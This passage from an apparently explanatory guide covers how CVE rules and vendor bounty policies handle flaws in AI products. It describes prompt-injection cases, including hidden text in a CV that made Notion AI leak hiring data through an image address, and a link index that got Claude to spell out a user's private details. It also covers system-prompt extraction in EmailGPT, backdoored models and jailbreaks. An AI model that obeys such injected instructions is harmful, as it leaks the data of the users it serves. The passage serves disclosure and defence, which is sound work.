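2. In almost all attacks, the model performs inference, the computation that turns input into output, as designed.
3. The attacks work on models in general, so an ID for one model gives its users nothing to act on.
4. The exploitable conditions, and the places to fix them, are in applications and frameworks.

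The CVE Program's rules cover more than fixable weaknesses. CNAs consider whether flaws can be fixed independently when deciding how many vulnerabilities to count, but they should assign an ID even when no fix is available. NVIDIA is right that a record helps most when readers can act on it, but they can sometimes do so without a patch, for instance by disconnecting a tool.

The weakest premise is that the model works as designed. A mail program that crashes on a malformed attachment also executes its code exactly as written, but people still consider it vulnerable because its developer intended something else. Model providers also intend certain behaviour, such as giving the developer's instructions more weight than a customer's email. When hidden text overrides those instructions, the computation is correct but the model has not done what its provider trained it to do. NVIDIA's own test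 is whether a model has failed its "intended inference function" in a way that violates a security property, which depends on what the provider intended. Outsiders can check a database's behaviour against its documented query language, but few providers describe a model's intended behaviour that precisely.

NVIDIA's argument that many attacks are general is stronger. Users would have learned little from eight separate IDs for the Inception jailbreak. But SQL injection is also a general attack, and individual cases still get IDs because only some products are vulnerable to it. An ID for a single model is pointless only if every model is about equally exposed. Exposure was not quite equal even for the CERT/CC jailbreaks, since the second list omits Meta AI and some vendors later changed their services.

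The last premise, about where the problems and remedies are, fits the published record. Maugeri found that about two thirds of AI-related vulnerabilities were conventional, as did Ma and colleagues. This is weaker support than it seems, because CNAs that think models fall outside the CVE system will not issue IDs for flaws in them, so few of those flaws will appear in the record.

One kind of attack NVIDIA describes uses model files in Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. NVIDIA rightly attributes this flaw to the format and the loading software, since converting the file to a safe format removes the danger without changing the model.

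NVIDIA's treatment of leaked training data is less convincing. An attacker may work out whether a certain person's record was in the training set, or get the model to repeat text it memorised. NVIDIA wants the surrounding system to prevent this, and suggests monitoring queries or using differential privacy. But differential privacy usually means adding noise during training to limit each record's influence on the result, and the developer of a wrapper can't do that to another company's model.

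NVIDIA blames jailbreaks on the application's failure to detect or limit hostile input. But a detector of hostile prompts is an inherently imperfect defence, so under rule 4.1.6 bypassing it would not normally count as a vulnerability in the application either. Attributing jailbreaks to the application instead of the model may therefore leave them without an ID.

The Program's own rule for products that depend on each other applies whether or not one of them is a model. If developers have a secure way to use another product's functionality, each application that uses it insecurely gets its own ID (rule 4.2.14). If there is no secure way, a single ID covers them all. The email assistant's developer could have required approval before sending, so the flaw is in the application, as NVIDIA would also conclude. But if a feature of a model exposed every application that used it, whatever the developers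 did, one ID for the shared feature would make more sense, though it would not settle which company is at fault.

#### The exception for poisoned models

NVIDIA makes one exception, for models trained on poisoned data. An attacker can add malicious examples to the training data so that the finished model misbehaves when its input contains a hidden trigger. For example, an image classifier might mislabel any picture that contains a certain mark. NVIDIA accepts that such a model may deserve a CVE ID, because the poisoned weights are a discrete file that people can track, but it thinks checks on where data and models come from will often work better.

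Under the CVE rules, CNAs may recognise a vulnerability in a product that someone has modified to be malicious, such as a program with an added backdoor (rule 4.1.8), but they must not do so for general-purpose malicious code (rule 4.1.7). A poisoned copy of a well-known model could therefore qualify, but a model that criminals built for their own use probably would not.

The exception also weakens the general argument. If weights can contain a vulnerability that someone put there on purpose, they can presumably also contain one that arose by accident. Suppose a particular string of characters reliably makes one version of a model ignore its developer's instructions but has no effect on other versions. Users would need to know which file is affected, just as they would in the poisoning case. NVIDIA does not explain why the attacker's intent should matter.

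### A separate process for AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues agree that much unwanted model behaviour is not a vulnerability, but they do not want to leave it to each application's design. They propose coordinated flaw disclosure (CFD), a process parallel to vulnerability disclosure with its own reports and identifiers. They define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. The invented refund policy easily fits this definition, as does a hiring model that treats one group of applicants worse than another.

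The vendor would set the standard in a model card. Existing model cards describe a model and its intended uses, and CFD would extend them to cover the whole system. The vendor would state what the system is for, with measurable targets where possible, and which known problems it does not expect to solve within a year. For a shop's chatbot, one target might be that at least 99 percent of its statements about refunds match the published policy.

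A user who finds a violation submits the input and the offending output. The vendor first checks that the examples support the claim, then whether the behaviour violates the model card. It can also reject a report on statistical grounds, for example if the user has picked out the only three wrong answers among thousands. The user can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the vendor's confidential data before it decides. For accepted flaws, the process would keep the examples and periodically retest them, because a later version of the model may bring the problem back.

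An obvious weakness of CFD is that vendors write the standard by which others judge them. Cattell and colleagues would let the maker of an unprotected language model declare prompt injection out of scope. They partly address this with a "common use" clause, which would expand the model card to include widespread uses, even those the vendor never planned. They don't specify how widespread a use must be. They also concede that one Mistral model's card was too sparse for the process. Many small wrapper developers have probably written no card.

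The proposal is best as an addition to the CVE system. It provides a way to handle the refund case, which the CVE rules do not. It would be a poor replacement for those rules in the invoice leak case, where users can already rely on an implicit policy and should not need to check whether the developer wrote it down.

### Judging by the outcome

A third approach is to consider only what the attacker achieved, regardless of how the model behaved. Cattell and colleagues cite Microsoft's bounty programme, which in 2024 excluded prompt injections unless they reached privileged information belonging to other users. They also note that a basic chatbot might not be vulnerable to an injection, while one with access to email or a calendar needs protection against it.

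According to Keller, the CVE Program's AI Working Group reached a similar early conclusion: injections that merely bypass detection generally should not get a CVE ID, but those with a classic security result, such as exposing personal data, can. This distinction matches rules 4.1.2 and 4.1.6 well, and it gives sensible answers in all five cases without anyone having to settle what a model was designed to do.

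But the definition also requires a weakness in a product, so the outcome can't be the only test. Suppose the email assistant shows its user the real recipient and the full text, and the user approves the message without reading it. The invoices still reach a stranger, but it is much harder to say what is wrong with the assistant. The outcome also doesn't identify the product to name in a record. To decide that, a CNA still has to ask, as NVIDIA did, where the exploitable condition is.

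### The CVE AI Working Group

The Program has been trying to settle these questions since August 2024, when, according to Keller, it formed the AI Working Group. By December, the group had about 30 members and had written a survey on which AI problems are "CVE-able". The CVE Board's minutes for that month (2024) record one member's worry that outside organisations might decide the matter first if there were no clear guidelines.

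The survey asked members for their views and for specific cases in which they would assign an ID. On 22 January 2025, the group reported "surprisingly mixed results" to the CVE Board (2025). The minutes give no figures, so we can't tell how large the disagreement was or which cases caused it. The group was also still working out how to distinguish terms such as "model", "system" and "parameters", which may explain some of the disagreement.

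Written guidance took longer. The CVE Board heard on 8 January 2025 that a document was being prepared for its review, and a working draft was circulating by 28 May, according to notes from that day (CVE Program, 2025). In June, the group told the Board to expect the first draft of a "playbook" for handling AI-related vulnerabilities by 7 July.

On 1 October 2025, the group presented the CVE Board with a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The draft covered prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files, among other problems. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. This is close to NVIDIA's position but weaker, since it doesn't rule out CVE IDs that name a model. The Board had not yet decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

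There is no clear sign that the Program has published the AI playbook since. Four weeks later, the CVE Board noted that its next workshop needed to cover AI-related vulnerabilities in more depth. In July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) held a large public forum on AI, but it was about the large number of vulnerabilities that AI tools now find in all kinds of software. The August 2026 operational rules list other documents that CNAs may find useful, but no AI playbook.

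CNAs therefore have to decide doubtful cases under the general rules. If a CNA can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign an ID, so that people can at least identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If consensus then forms around such issues, the Program must consider whether to update its rules.

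## Where a report goes and what vendors accept

A vendor has usually accepted or closed a report long before any CNA considers assigning a CVE ID. The vendor decides under its disclosure policy, a public statement of how to report flaws, which flaws it accepts and whether it pays for reports. A policy can cover more or less than the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, and many makers of AI products have not published one.

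### What AI vendors publish

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. They chose the vendors from lists by Gartner, a market research company, covering nine kinds of AI product, including language models, code assistants and generative AI applications. They looked for each vendor's policy in security.txt files (which websites use to publish a contact for security reports), on the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and huntr, and through web searches, then checked the vendor's own website.

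Of the vendors studied, 96, or 36 percent, had no discoverable way to report a flaw. About 40 percent ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid reports, and 16 percent accepted reports without paying. Another 21 vendors gave only an email address or similar contact. Model providers were the easiest to reach, with 8 percent lacking a channel, compared with 68 percent of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms.

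The team then split the 168 documents into 1,011 parts, such as scope, rewards and legal protection, and searched them for AI terms. Only 48 vendors, or 18 percent, mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The team cut the relevant passages into 422 short units and labelled each by theme. Two researchers separately labelled the same 100 units and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One of the two then labelled the rest.

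Piao and colleagues used this material to sort the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 vendors proactive because they explain how they treat AI flaws. Most of these are model providers. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively invite reports of AI flaws and give examples of what they want. Another 29, such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, mostly just list the AI products or types of flaw they accept. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, offer a separate, unpaid channel for AI issues instead of treating them as ordinary vulnerabilities.

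The largest group is the 115 vendors whose policies don't mention AI flaws. They are typically companies that make generative AI applications, so a researcher would expect to find most wrappers among them. These vendors may still act on a report. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had no AI terms in its policy but fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Forty-nine of the 115 host their policies on bounty platforms, and two such platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, let a researcher label a report as an LLM flaw without knowing whether the vendor accepts that kind of report.

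The last 103 vendors are classed as "restrictive", and many of them are data science companies. The name is a little misleading, because only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. For example, the shopping site Skroutz excludes its chatbot, and the bank Nubank excludes LLM applications but described this as temporary. The other 96 are the vendors with no reporting channel, and many of these may be young companies that never wrote a policy. The boundaries between the profiles are approximate, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse add up to 53, more than the 48 that mention AI vulnerabilities.

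The sample leaves out companies that only add an AI chatbot to their website, such as the shop in the earlier examples. Piao and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to smaller vendors that use off-the-shelf AI components. Their preliminary look at such vendors suggested that these companies had not yet written terms for AI flaws. The share of all wrappers with no reporting channel is therefore probably higher than 36 percent.

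### Which flaws vendors put in scope

Piao and colleagues counted how often vendors' policies placed each type of AI flaw in or out of scope. The table gives six of these types. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as the invented refund policy.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
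| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Prompt injection comes up only 14 times across the 264 vendors, so a researcher who finds a prompt injection vulnerability in an AI product will rarely find a written statement of whether the vendor accepts such reports.

Vendors were most consistent about flaws they defined by outcome. None excluded unauthorised access to data, but four excluded prompt injection, even though an injection can give an attacker that access. It therefore helps researchers to describe the outcome first. A report titled "A stranger's email can make the assistant send out invoices" is harder to reject than one titled "Prompt injection in the email assistant", even if the evidence is identical.

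Of the vendors that excluded some AI flaws, eight said the flaws had no demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said nobody could reproduce the results reliably. Four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem. A good report can answer the objections about impact and reproducibility with evidence. It is less able to answer the objection that the behaviour is expected, unless the researcher can show that the product breaks a promise.

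Vendors also disagree about what these reports are worth. Among 33 bounty programmes with public rates for AI flaws, 20 used the same rates as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws of comparable severity and four paid less. A vendor that pays for a report won't necessarily publish an advisory.

Policies also change quickly. Piao and colleagues used archived copies to trace 205 AI-related changes between December 2018 and August 2025, and more than half concerned scope or which flaws were eligible. Saving a dated copy of the policy before testing is useful in case the vendor changes its terms before it reads the report.

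### The terms of four model providers

#### Google

Google introduced a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) reports that Google's existing programmes had already paid more than 430,000 dollars for AI-related issues. The new programme covers flaws in which interaction with a language model or other generative system is integral.

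Press accounts of the new terms conflict somewhat. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. A news report from the same week, heise online's *Google*, says the qualifying flaws include prompt injections that the victim cannot see and that change the state of the victim's account. Both accounts can be right if Google excludes injection as a technique but accepts reports of the damage it does. The rewards fit this reading. SecurityWeek reports top rewards of 20,000 dollars for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and 15,000 dollars for one that steals sensitive data. Multipliers for good reports can raise the total to 30,000 dollars.

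Google's earlier *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why the company excludes jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who performs it, so its effect on other people is hard to assess. Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same one. Google wants users to send complaints about content through the product's feedback button instead. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that this button records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour.

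A report of a serious vulnerability does not always earn a reward. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, describes how Google handled reports about Antigravity, its AI code editor. Google listed data theft and code execution through injected text in the editor's browser agent as "known issues", so reports of them earned nothing. It flagged one report about the editor as intended behaviour, although it was also working on the problems it had listed. The difference between "known" and "intended" may matter little to a researcher in practice, but users need to know which label applies because a vendor is likely to fix only the known problems.

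#### Microsoft

Under its 2024 bounty terms, Microsoft judged prompt injections by their outcome. It also has a separate table for rating the severity of AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had changed its AI terms more often than any other vendor in their sample, mainly to adjust how it evaluates and pays for reports.

Microsoft's wording also shows how hard it is to adapt the old standard of reproducibility. Microsoft describes an adversarial perturbation, an input altered so that a model misinterprets it, as resulting in "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Taken literally, this excludes an altered input that works three times in ten. Meta has similarly excluded results that a tester cannot consistently reproduce.

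#### OpenAI

OpenAI invites researchers to report vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws "in our systems" through its bug bounty. As of August 2025, it did not want reports about the model's behaviour sent to the bounty. It argued, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, that such issues do not suit a bounty because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" and usually take significant research to solve. It offered a separate channel for these reports, which paid no rewards.

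This argument has some merit, since a company that pays for every jailbreak could receive an almost endless supply of them. But it is weaker for an injection that moves data, because the company can often block that path in ordinary code even if the model remains just as susceptible to injection.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic, by contrast, was actively seeking reports on safety concerns in its Claude models by August 2025. Piao and colleagues report that it had expanded its bounty programme because it expected safeguards to improve with attention.

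A more recent case involved data theft. In July, Willison (2026) described an attack in which a web page offered Claude an alphabetical index of user profiles, with a separate link for each letter. Claude could spell out private information to the page's owner by following the links. The researchers extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by stopping Claude's fetching tool from following links in fetched pages. It paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally.

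### A flaw in someone else's application

These programmes are designed for the companies' own products. Google's covers Search, the Gemini apps and Workspace applications such as Gmail, and OpenAI's covers its own systems. If an email assistant built by another company sends out invoices, the model provider can reasonably reply that it did not build the mail tool.

The application developer may have a matching exclusion. A version of Notion's policy rules out vulnerabilities in third-party services "unless specific mitigations from Notion are required". If a developer with such a policy considers the model a third-party service, both companies could close the same report without breaking their own policies. With an exception like Notion's, the researcher can get around this by naming something the developer itself could change. For the email assistant, the report could propose that the assistant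 ask for approval before sending any mail. Three of the vendors that most actively invite AI reports ask researchers for recommendations like this anyway.

The developer is usually the better company to contact first, because it knows which model the product uses and what the tools can do, and it holds the logs. The provider should also hear about the flaw if the attack text works outside the product, for example when the researcher sends it directly to the model with a similar system prompt. A message that makes a model ignore the developer's instructions in three unrelated products probably concerns the provider as well as the three developers.

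Outsiders often can't tell which model a wrapper uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors forward relevant reports to the model provider, or disclose which AI services they depend on and direct researchers to those companies' policies. Forwarding is more useful for model-mediated flaws, because the provider's engineers would want the system prompt and the exact request the wrapper sent, and a researcher who has only a link to the provider's policy lacks both.

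### What to put in a report on a wrapper

A report on a wrapper needs more detail than one on the mail program's attachment flaw. For the invoice leak, a researcher might provide:

- the product's name and version, the type of account, and which tools were on (here, the assistant could send mail without approval)
- the model's name and version as the product displays them, or a statement that they are unknown
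- the date and time of every try, with the time zone, so that the developer can find the requests in its logs
- any visible settings, such as memory of past conversations or the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens
- the complete customer message, including the hidden text, along with the user's request and the assistant's full reply
- the number of tries and the number that succeeded, with the failures included
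- the harm, which here is that a test invoice left one person's mailbox and arrived at an address that belongs to someone else

The last item is often decisive, given Google's objection that a jailbreak affects only the tester's own session. The researcher can answer this objection by creating a victim account and an attacker account, and filling the victim's mailbox with invented invoices. The researcher can then demonstrate harm to a second person without exposing anyone's real data.

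A control test also helps. If the researcher sends the same customer message without its hidden text and the assistant sends no invoice, the hidden text is the likely cause. If the assistant still sends one, it may attach invoices routinely, which is a different flaw.

Google's programme requires researchers to verify their own reports and show a clear threat in plain language, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A few vendors also require researchers to disclose any use of AI in producing a report. A language model can write a fluent description of an attack that never worked, so vendors have good reason to give logs more weight than the written description.

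#### How many tries are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 5 percent of the time has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 60 tries (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). An engineer who tries it five times has only a 23 percent chance of seeing it work.

The number of tries needed rises quickly as the success rate falls. For a 95 percent chance of at least one success, an engineer needs nine tries at a success rate of 30 percent, 59 at 5 percent and 299 at 1 percent. A report should therefore state the rate so that the vendor knows how long to keep testing.

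The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout and that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another. The tries are roughly independent if each starts in a new conversation with memory turned off. They are not if all 60 are in one conversation, because the model then receives its earlier refusals in its input and may be more likely to refuse again. The assumptions can also fail if the wrapper stores and reuses answers, if a filter starts blocking the account after several attempts, or if the provider updates the model partway through.

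The rate in a report is also only an estimate. Three successes in 60 tries suggest a rate of 5 percent, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 percent. If the true rate is 1 percent, another 60 tries have only a 45 percent chance of producing at least one success. A vendor that sees no successes should ask about differences in settings before it closes the report.

The same caution applies when a vendor tests a change. If 60 tries all fail, the true rate is probably below 5 percent, though not necessarily zero, because an attack with a higher rate would succeed at least once in more than 95 percent of such tests. A low rate is not necessarily a low risk. At a success rate of 5 percent, an attacker who sends the customer's message to 1,000 users of the email assistant can expect about 50 sets of invoices if every user asks for a summary.

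### Permission from two companies

Testing someone else's software can break computer crime laws or a company's terms of service. Many disclosure policies include a safe harbour, in which the company authorises good-faith research and promises not to take legal action over it. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18 percent of the others. Vendors that don't mention AI in their policies, including many makers of AI applications, are thus less likely to protect the people who test their products.

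Permission is more complicated for a wrapper because every test also uses the model provider's service. Suppose the developer of the email assistant gives a researcher written permission to try 60 injections, all of which go to the provider through the developer's API key. The provider has not agreed to the tests, and its terms may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards. It could ban the researcher from its products and might also suspend the developer's account, which would disable the assistant for every customer.

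Likewise, a provider that welcomes attacks on its model cannot authorise attacks on the developer's server. For Google-branded services that partners operate, Google similarly says in its general reward programme rules that it cannot authorise testing on the owners' behalf.

In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, for good-faith security research. The policy restrains federal prosecutors but does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. It was also unclear how far "security research" covered work on a model's harmful or biased output. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrated flaws.

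HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, has tried to close this gap. On 20 January 2026, it announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a framework that companies can use to authorise AI testing and protect the testers (HackerOne, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, it builds on a similar HackerOne text from 2022 for ordinary software. CyberScoop reports that the new framework also covers AI safety and unintended behaviour that can affect security. This matters for research on jailbreaks and harmful output, because a researcher can't be sure that a promise about "security research" covers that work.

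The framework binds only companies that adopt it. If the email assistant's developer adopts it and the model provider does not, the provider could still take action against the researcher. Protection also depends on what counts as good faith. In its general definition of the term, HackerOne excludes research done for extortion and advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they start.

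A cautious researcher would ask the developer to confirm that the provider allows the planned tests, and would keep the confirmation. If the wrapper is open source, the researcher can instead run a private copy with their own API key, so that the tests don't put other users or the developer's account at risk. The provider's terms still apply, now directly to the researcher.

### Valid reports that were closed

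A researcher can follow all of this advice and still have a valid report closed. In 2026, this happened to several people who reported the same flaw in Lovable, a service for building software by talking to an AI.

Between 3 February and 20 April 2026, any logged-in Lovable user with a link to a public project could read its source code and its owner's conversations with the AI. The flaw was conventional, because exploiting it did not require a model. According to Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026), the company had originally allowed this access so that people could learn from each other's projects, but many users thought "public" referred only to their finished website. Lovable removed the access during 2025, then accidentally restored it with a server change in February 2026.

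The first report arrived through HackerOne on 22 February. HackerOne's staff, who sorted incoming reports for Lovable, closed it and later reports without passing them on. They relied on notes that Lovable had never updated, which still described public chats as intended behaviour. A researcher disclosed the flaw publicly on 20 April, 57 days after the first report, and Lovable fixed it within two hours.

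Lovable repeated the mistake in its first public reply. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the company said that it "did not suffer a data breach" and called the exposed data "intentional behaviour". Lovable then blamed its documentation and later HackerOne, before issuing a partial apology the same day. Two days later, it accepted responsibility for the outdated notes and thanked the researchers.

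The researcher who went public gave a different account. In statements quoted by The Stack, the researcher said that Lovable had marked a report of 3 March as triaged, added ownership checks for new projects and left old ones open. In the researcher's test, the server refused access to a project from April 2026 but returned the full source code of an older one by the same developer. These claims seem to contradict Lovable's statement that its security team never saw the reports. Lovable had made new projects private by default in November 2025, which could be an innocent explanation for the test result. It would not explain the triaged label, though HackerOne's staff may have applied it.

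Notion, whose note-taking product includes an AI assistant, had a similar problem with a flaw exploited through the model. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a job applicant's CV, in tiny white text on a white background. When a user asked Notion AI to update a hiring document from the CV, the assistant inserted an image whose web address contained the document's text. Notion saved the edit before asking the user to approve it, so the browser had already requested the image and sent the text to the attacker. The text included salary expectations and notes on candidates.

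According to PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, PromptArmor reported the flaw through HackerOne on 24 December 2025 and rewrote the report the same day in the requested format. Five days later, it received the reply "we're closing this finding as `Not Applicable`". Closing the report this way had the same effect as calling the behaviour intended, though it did not quite make that claim. PromptArmor published on 7 January 2026. Notion's team contacted PromptArmor that day, explained that HackerOne's staff had handled the report before it reached them, and had a fix running by that night.

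In both cases, the people who closed the report did not work for the vendor, and the vendor acted within a day of publication. A researcher whose report is closed should therefore ask whether the vendor's own security team has seen it. Quoting the vendor's current documentation also helps. Lovable's triage staff might have noticed that their notes were out of date if a report had quoted the company's decision to make chats private.

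Under the version of Notion's policy mentioned above, researchers whose reports are closed can appeal through HackerOne's mediation service, but not by email or through customer support. PromptArmor's timeline lists no such appeal, so it is unclear whether mediation would have worked.

Reports that vendors handle quietly attract less attention than the Lovable and Notion cases, which became known because researchers went public, so those two cases don't show that publication is generally the fastest way to get a fix. PromptArmor also reported flaws in Superhuman, an email application, where a malicious message made the AI submit the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's online form. This attack is nearly the same as the invoice leak, and Superhuman quickly escalated the report.

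### When nobody answers

Some developers never reply, as happened with EmailGPT. A researcher should first make sure the report has reached a person. If nobody answers at the address in security.txt or on the website, the researcher can send customer support a short message asking for a security contact, without describing the flaw. A wrapper's model provider may be able to help, because it bills the developer and presumably has a working address. It probably won't reveal that address, but it might forward a message.

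The researcher can then ask CERT/CC to coordinate. The request should include the full report, a dated list of every attempt to reach the developer, and the planned publication date. A coordinator's message may get more attention than one from a stranger. CERT/CC can also contact the provider and the makers of other affected wrappers, as it contacted several vendors about the two jailbreaks.

CERT/CC can't force anyone to act, and coordinators have also found AI cases difficult. In 2024, Householder, Sarvepalli, Havrilla and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a report on lessons from coordinating such cases. Piao and colleagues cite it for the point that AI flaws are hard to classify, report and fix, because they often involve probabilistic systems and fall outside the usual models of an attack. Piao and colleagues also describe an earlier disclosure in which Boucher and Anderson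 told several companies that hidden characters could mislead their commercial language-processing systems. The two received little response, and most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time.

If the deadline passes without an answer, the researcher can publish. Users of a hosted wrapper cannot install a patch, so the most useful part of the publication is the steps they can take themselves. In its article on Notion AI, PromptArmor explained how administrators could restrict connected data sources and turn off web search, and how individual users could require confirmation for web requests. The email assistant's users could disconnect their mailboxes until the developer responds.

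## How a wrapper flaw gets a CVE ID and a severity score

For the mail program's attachment flaw, the vendor would probably assign the CVE ID itself. Most wrapper developers can't do that because they are not CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), of which there are a little over 530, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'* (2026). The researcher therefore has to find a CNA whose scope covers the product and convince it that the flaw qualifies.

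### Who assigns the ID

The CVE Program's current rules, version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. Under rule 4.2.1, the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) with the most appropriate scope, often the product's supplier, has the right of first refusal, so the researcher must contact it first. CNAs must not assign IDs outside their scope, so a model provider that is a CNA only for its own products can't assign one for another company's email assistant.

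If the developer is not a CNA, a security company may be able to assign an ID for a flaw its own staff found. GitHub assigns IDs for many open-source projects, and national bodies such as INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, assign them for flaws they coordinate. The CNA of last resort covers the remaining cases.

The next step after a refusal depends on whether the flaw is already public. In the table, a Root is an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs.

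| The flaw | The CNA's response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Public | It refuses, or does not answer within 72 hours | A Root decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If so, the Root has another CNA assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal |
| Unpublished | It finds no vulnerability | The researcher has to use the Program's dispute process |
| Unpublished | It accepts the vulnerability but declines to assign an ID | A requester that is itself a CNA with suitable scope can assign one, or ask a CNA of last resort to do it |

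The last row is new in version 4.2.0. Its wording doesn't make clear whether a researcher who does not work for a CNA can also go straight to the CNA of last resort. It seems they can, since the Program explains in its summary of the change that a dispute is unnecessary when both sides agree that the vulnerability exists.

The rules require a CNA to respond in a timely way to a request about an unpublished flaw, but they set no deadline in hours. A researcher who gets no response can complain to the CNA's Root, or can publish, after which the 72-hour rule applies. This gives impatient researchers a reason to publish early, even though the system is meant to support private reporting.

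The August revision also requires a CNA to offer some way to request an ID without conditions that would prevent assignment or publication. A CNA that doesn't do so gives up its right of first refusal, and the researcher can ask another CNA. This could help when an AI vendor takes reports only through a bounty platform whose terms forbid researchers to publish.

A wrapper depends on another company's model, so it may be unclear which company's scope covers a flaw. A supplier CNA that learns of a flaw in a component it uses must notify the component's supplier and give it the first chance to assign the ID, if that supplier is also a CNA. For example, if the email assistant's developer is a CNA and thinks a flaw in the model caused the invoice leak, it would have to pass the case to the model provider, which might disagree. If the scopes of both CNAs cover the flaw and they can't agree on who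 assigns the ID, the lowest-level organisation above both of them decides.

### When a CNA should assign one

Under rule 4.2.2, a CNA should assign an ID if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product is within its scope. The CNA decides what counts as reasonable evidence, so a log showing three successes in 60 tries could be enough.

The publicity requirement matters most for hosted services. If the email assistant's developer blocks the leak on its own server and nobody publishes the flaw, it can't have an ID, because CNAs must reject IDs for vulnerabilities that remain secret. Under the same rule, though, a CNA should disclose a vulnerability itself if it could cause significant harm, or if people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. The invoice leak meets that standard even after the server fix, because customers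 may still need to work out whose invoices leaked, even though they have nothing to install.

Products that were never publicly available should not get CVE IDs. A company's internal assistant would normally be excluded, even if it were built on the same model and had the same flaw.

Under rule 4.2.3, a CNA can't reject the invoice leak merely because the assistant is hosted or uses a language model. In an unusual case, the CNA should consult others who know the subject before applying the rule that doubtful cases get an ID.

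The CNA must publish the record within 72 hours of making an ID public. The record also needs at least one other public source, such as the researcher's own article. Anyone can then dispute the decision or the content of the record, though CNAs should first try to resolve the disagreement informally. To mark a record as disputed, the CNA must add a "disputed" tag and an explanation. The record stays online with both, so readers can see, for example, that the developer regards the behaviour as intended. If the CNA concludes there was no vulnerability, it can reject the record instead.

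### Hosted services and affected versions

A record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" if every product it lists exists only as a fully hosted service. If customers can also install one of the products on their own machines, the CNA must leave the tag off. A company's security team could learn from the tag on the email assistant's record that it need not look for a copy on its computers, but not whether the developer has fixed the flaw.

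Version numbers are less useful for such products, but CNAs can also use dates to identify an affected product. Suppose the developer released the mail tool on 1 March and began requiring approval for outgoing mail on 20 June. The record could give those two dates as the start and end of the affected period.

A change in the model alone is harder to record. Suppose the provider updates the model on 10 May and the researcher's attack stops working, but the wrapper's version stays the same. Ending the affected period on 10 May would be risky, since a slightly different wording of the attack might still work. A more careful record would keep the wrapper's version listed as affected, name the model and the test dates in the description, and list a fix only after the wrapper changes or there is further evidence. CNAs should update a record when important information changes, so they can correct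 it later if the next model brings the problem back.

The rules don't require a record to name the model, but readers can't reproduce the test without knowing which model was used. A CNA could also list the model as a second affected product, but that would imply the model itself is vulnerable, which the evidence from one wrapper may not support.

### EmailGPT, a wrapper whose developer never replied

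EmailGPT was an API service and Chrome extension that used OpenAI's GPT models to help people write emails in Gmail. Mohammed Alshehri, a security researcher, found that users could make it reveal its system prompt or carry out requests unrelated to email. His research centre, then part of Synopsys, now belongs to Black Duck, a software security company.

According to Black Duck (2024), the centre tried to contact the developers on 26 February, 4 April and 1 May 2024 and received no answer. It published on 5 June, 100 days after the first attempt and past its 90-day deadline. It advised removing the application from networks immediately because there was no fix.

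Synopsys was itself CNA. The CVE Program's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024) shows that it reserved the ID on 21 May and published the record on 5 June, the same day as the advisory. Under the current rules, the steps would look like this:

1. The developers appear not to have been a CNA, so they had no right of first refusal. Synopsys could assign the ID if its scope covered flaws its own researchers found.
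2. CNAs should make a reasonable effort to notify a supplier that is not a CNA. Three attempts over nine weeks easily meet that standard.
3. Synopsys had evidence and planned to publish, which satisfies the remaining conditions in rule 4.2.2.
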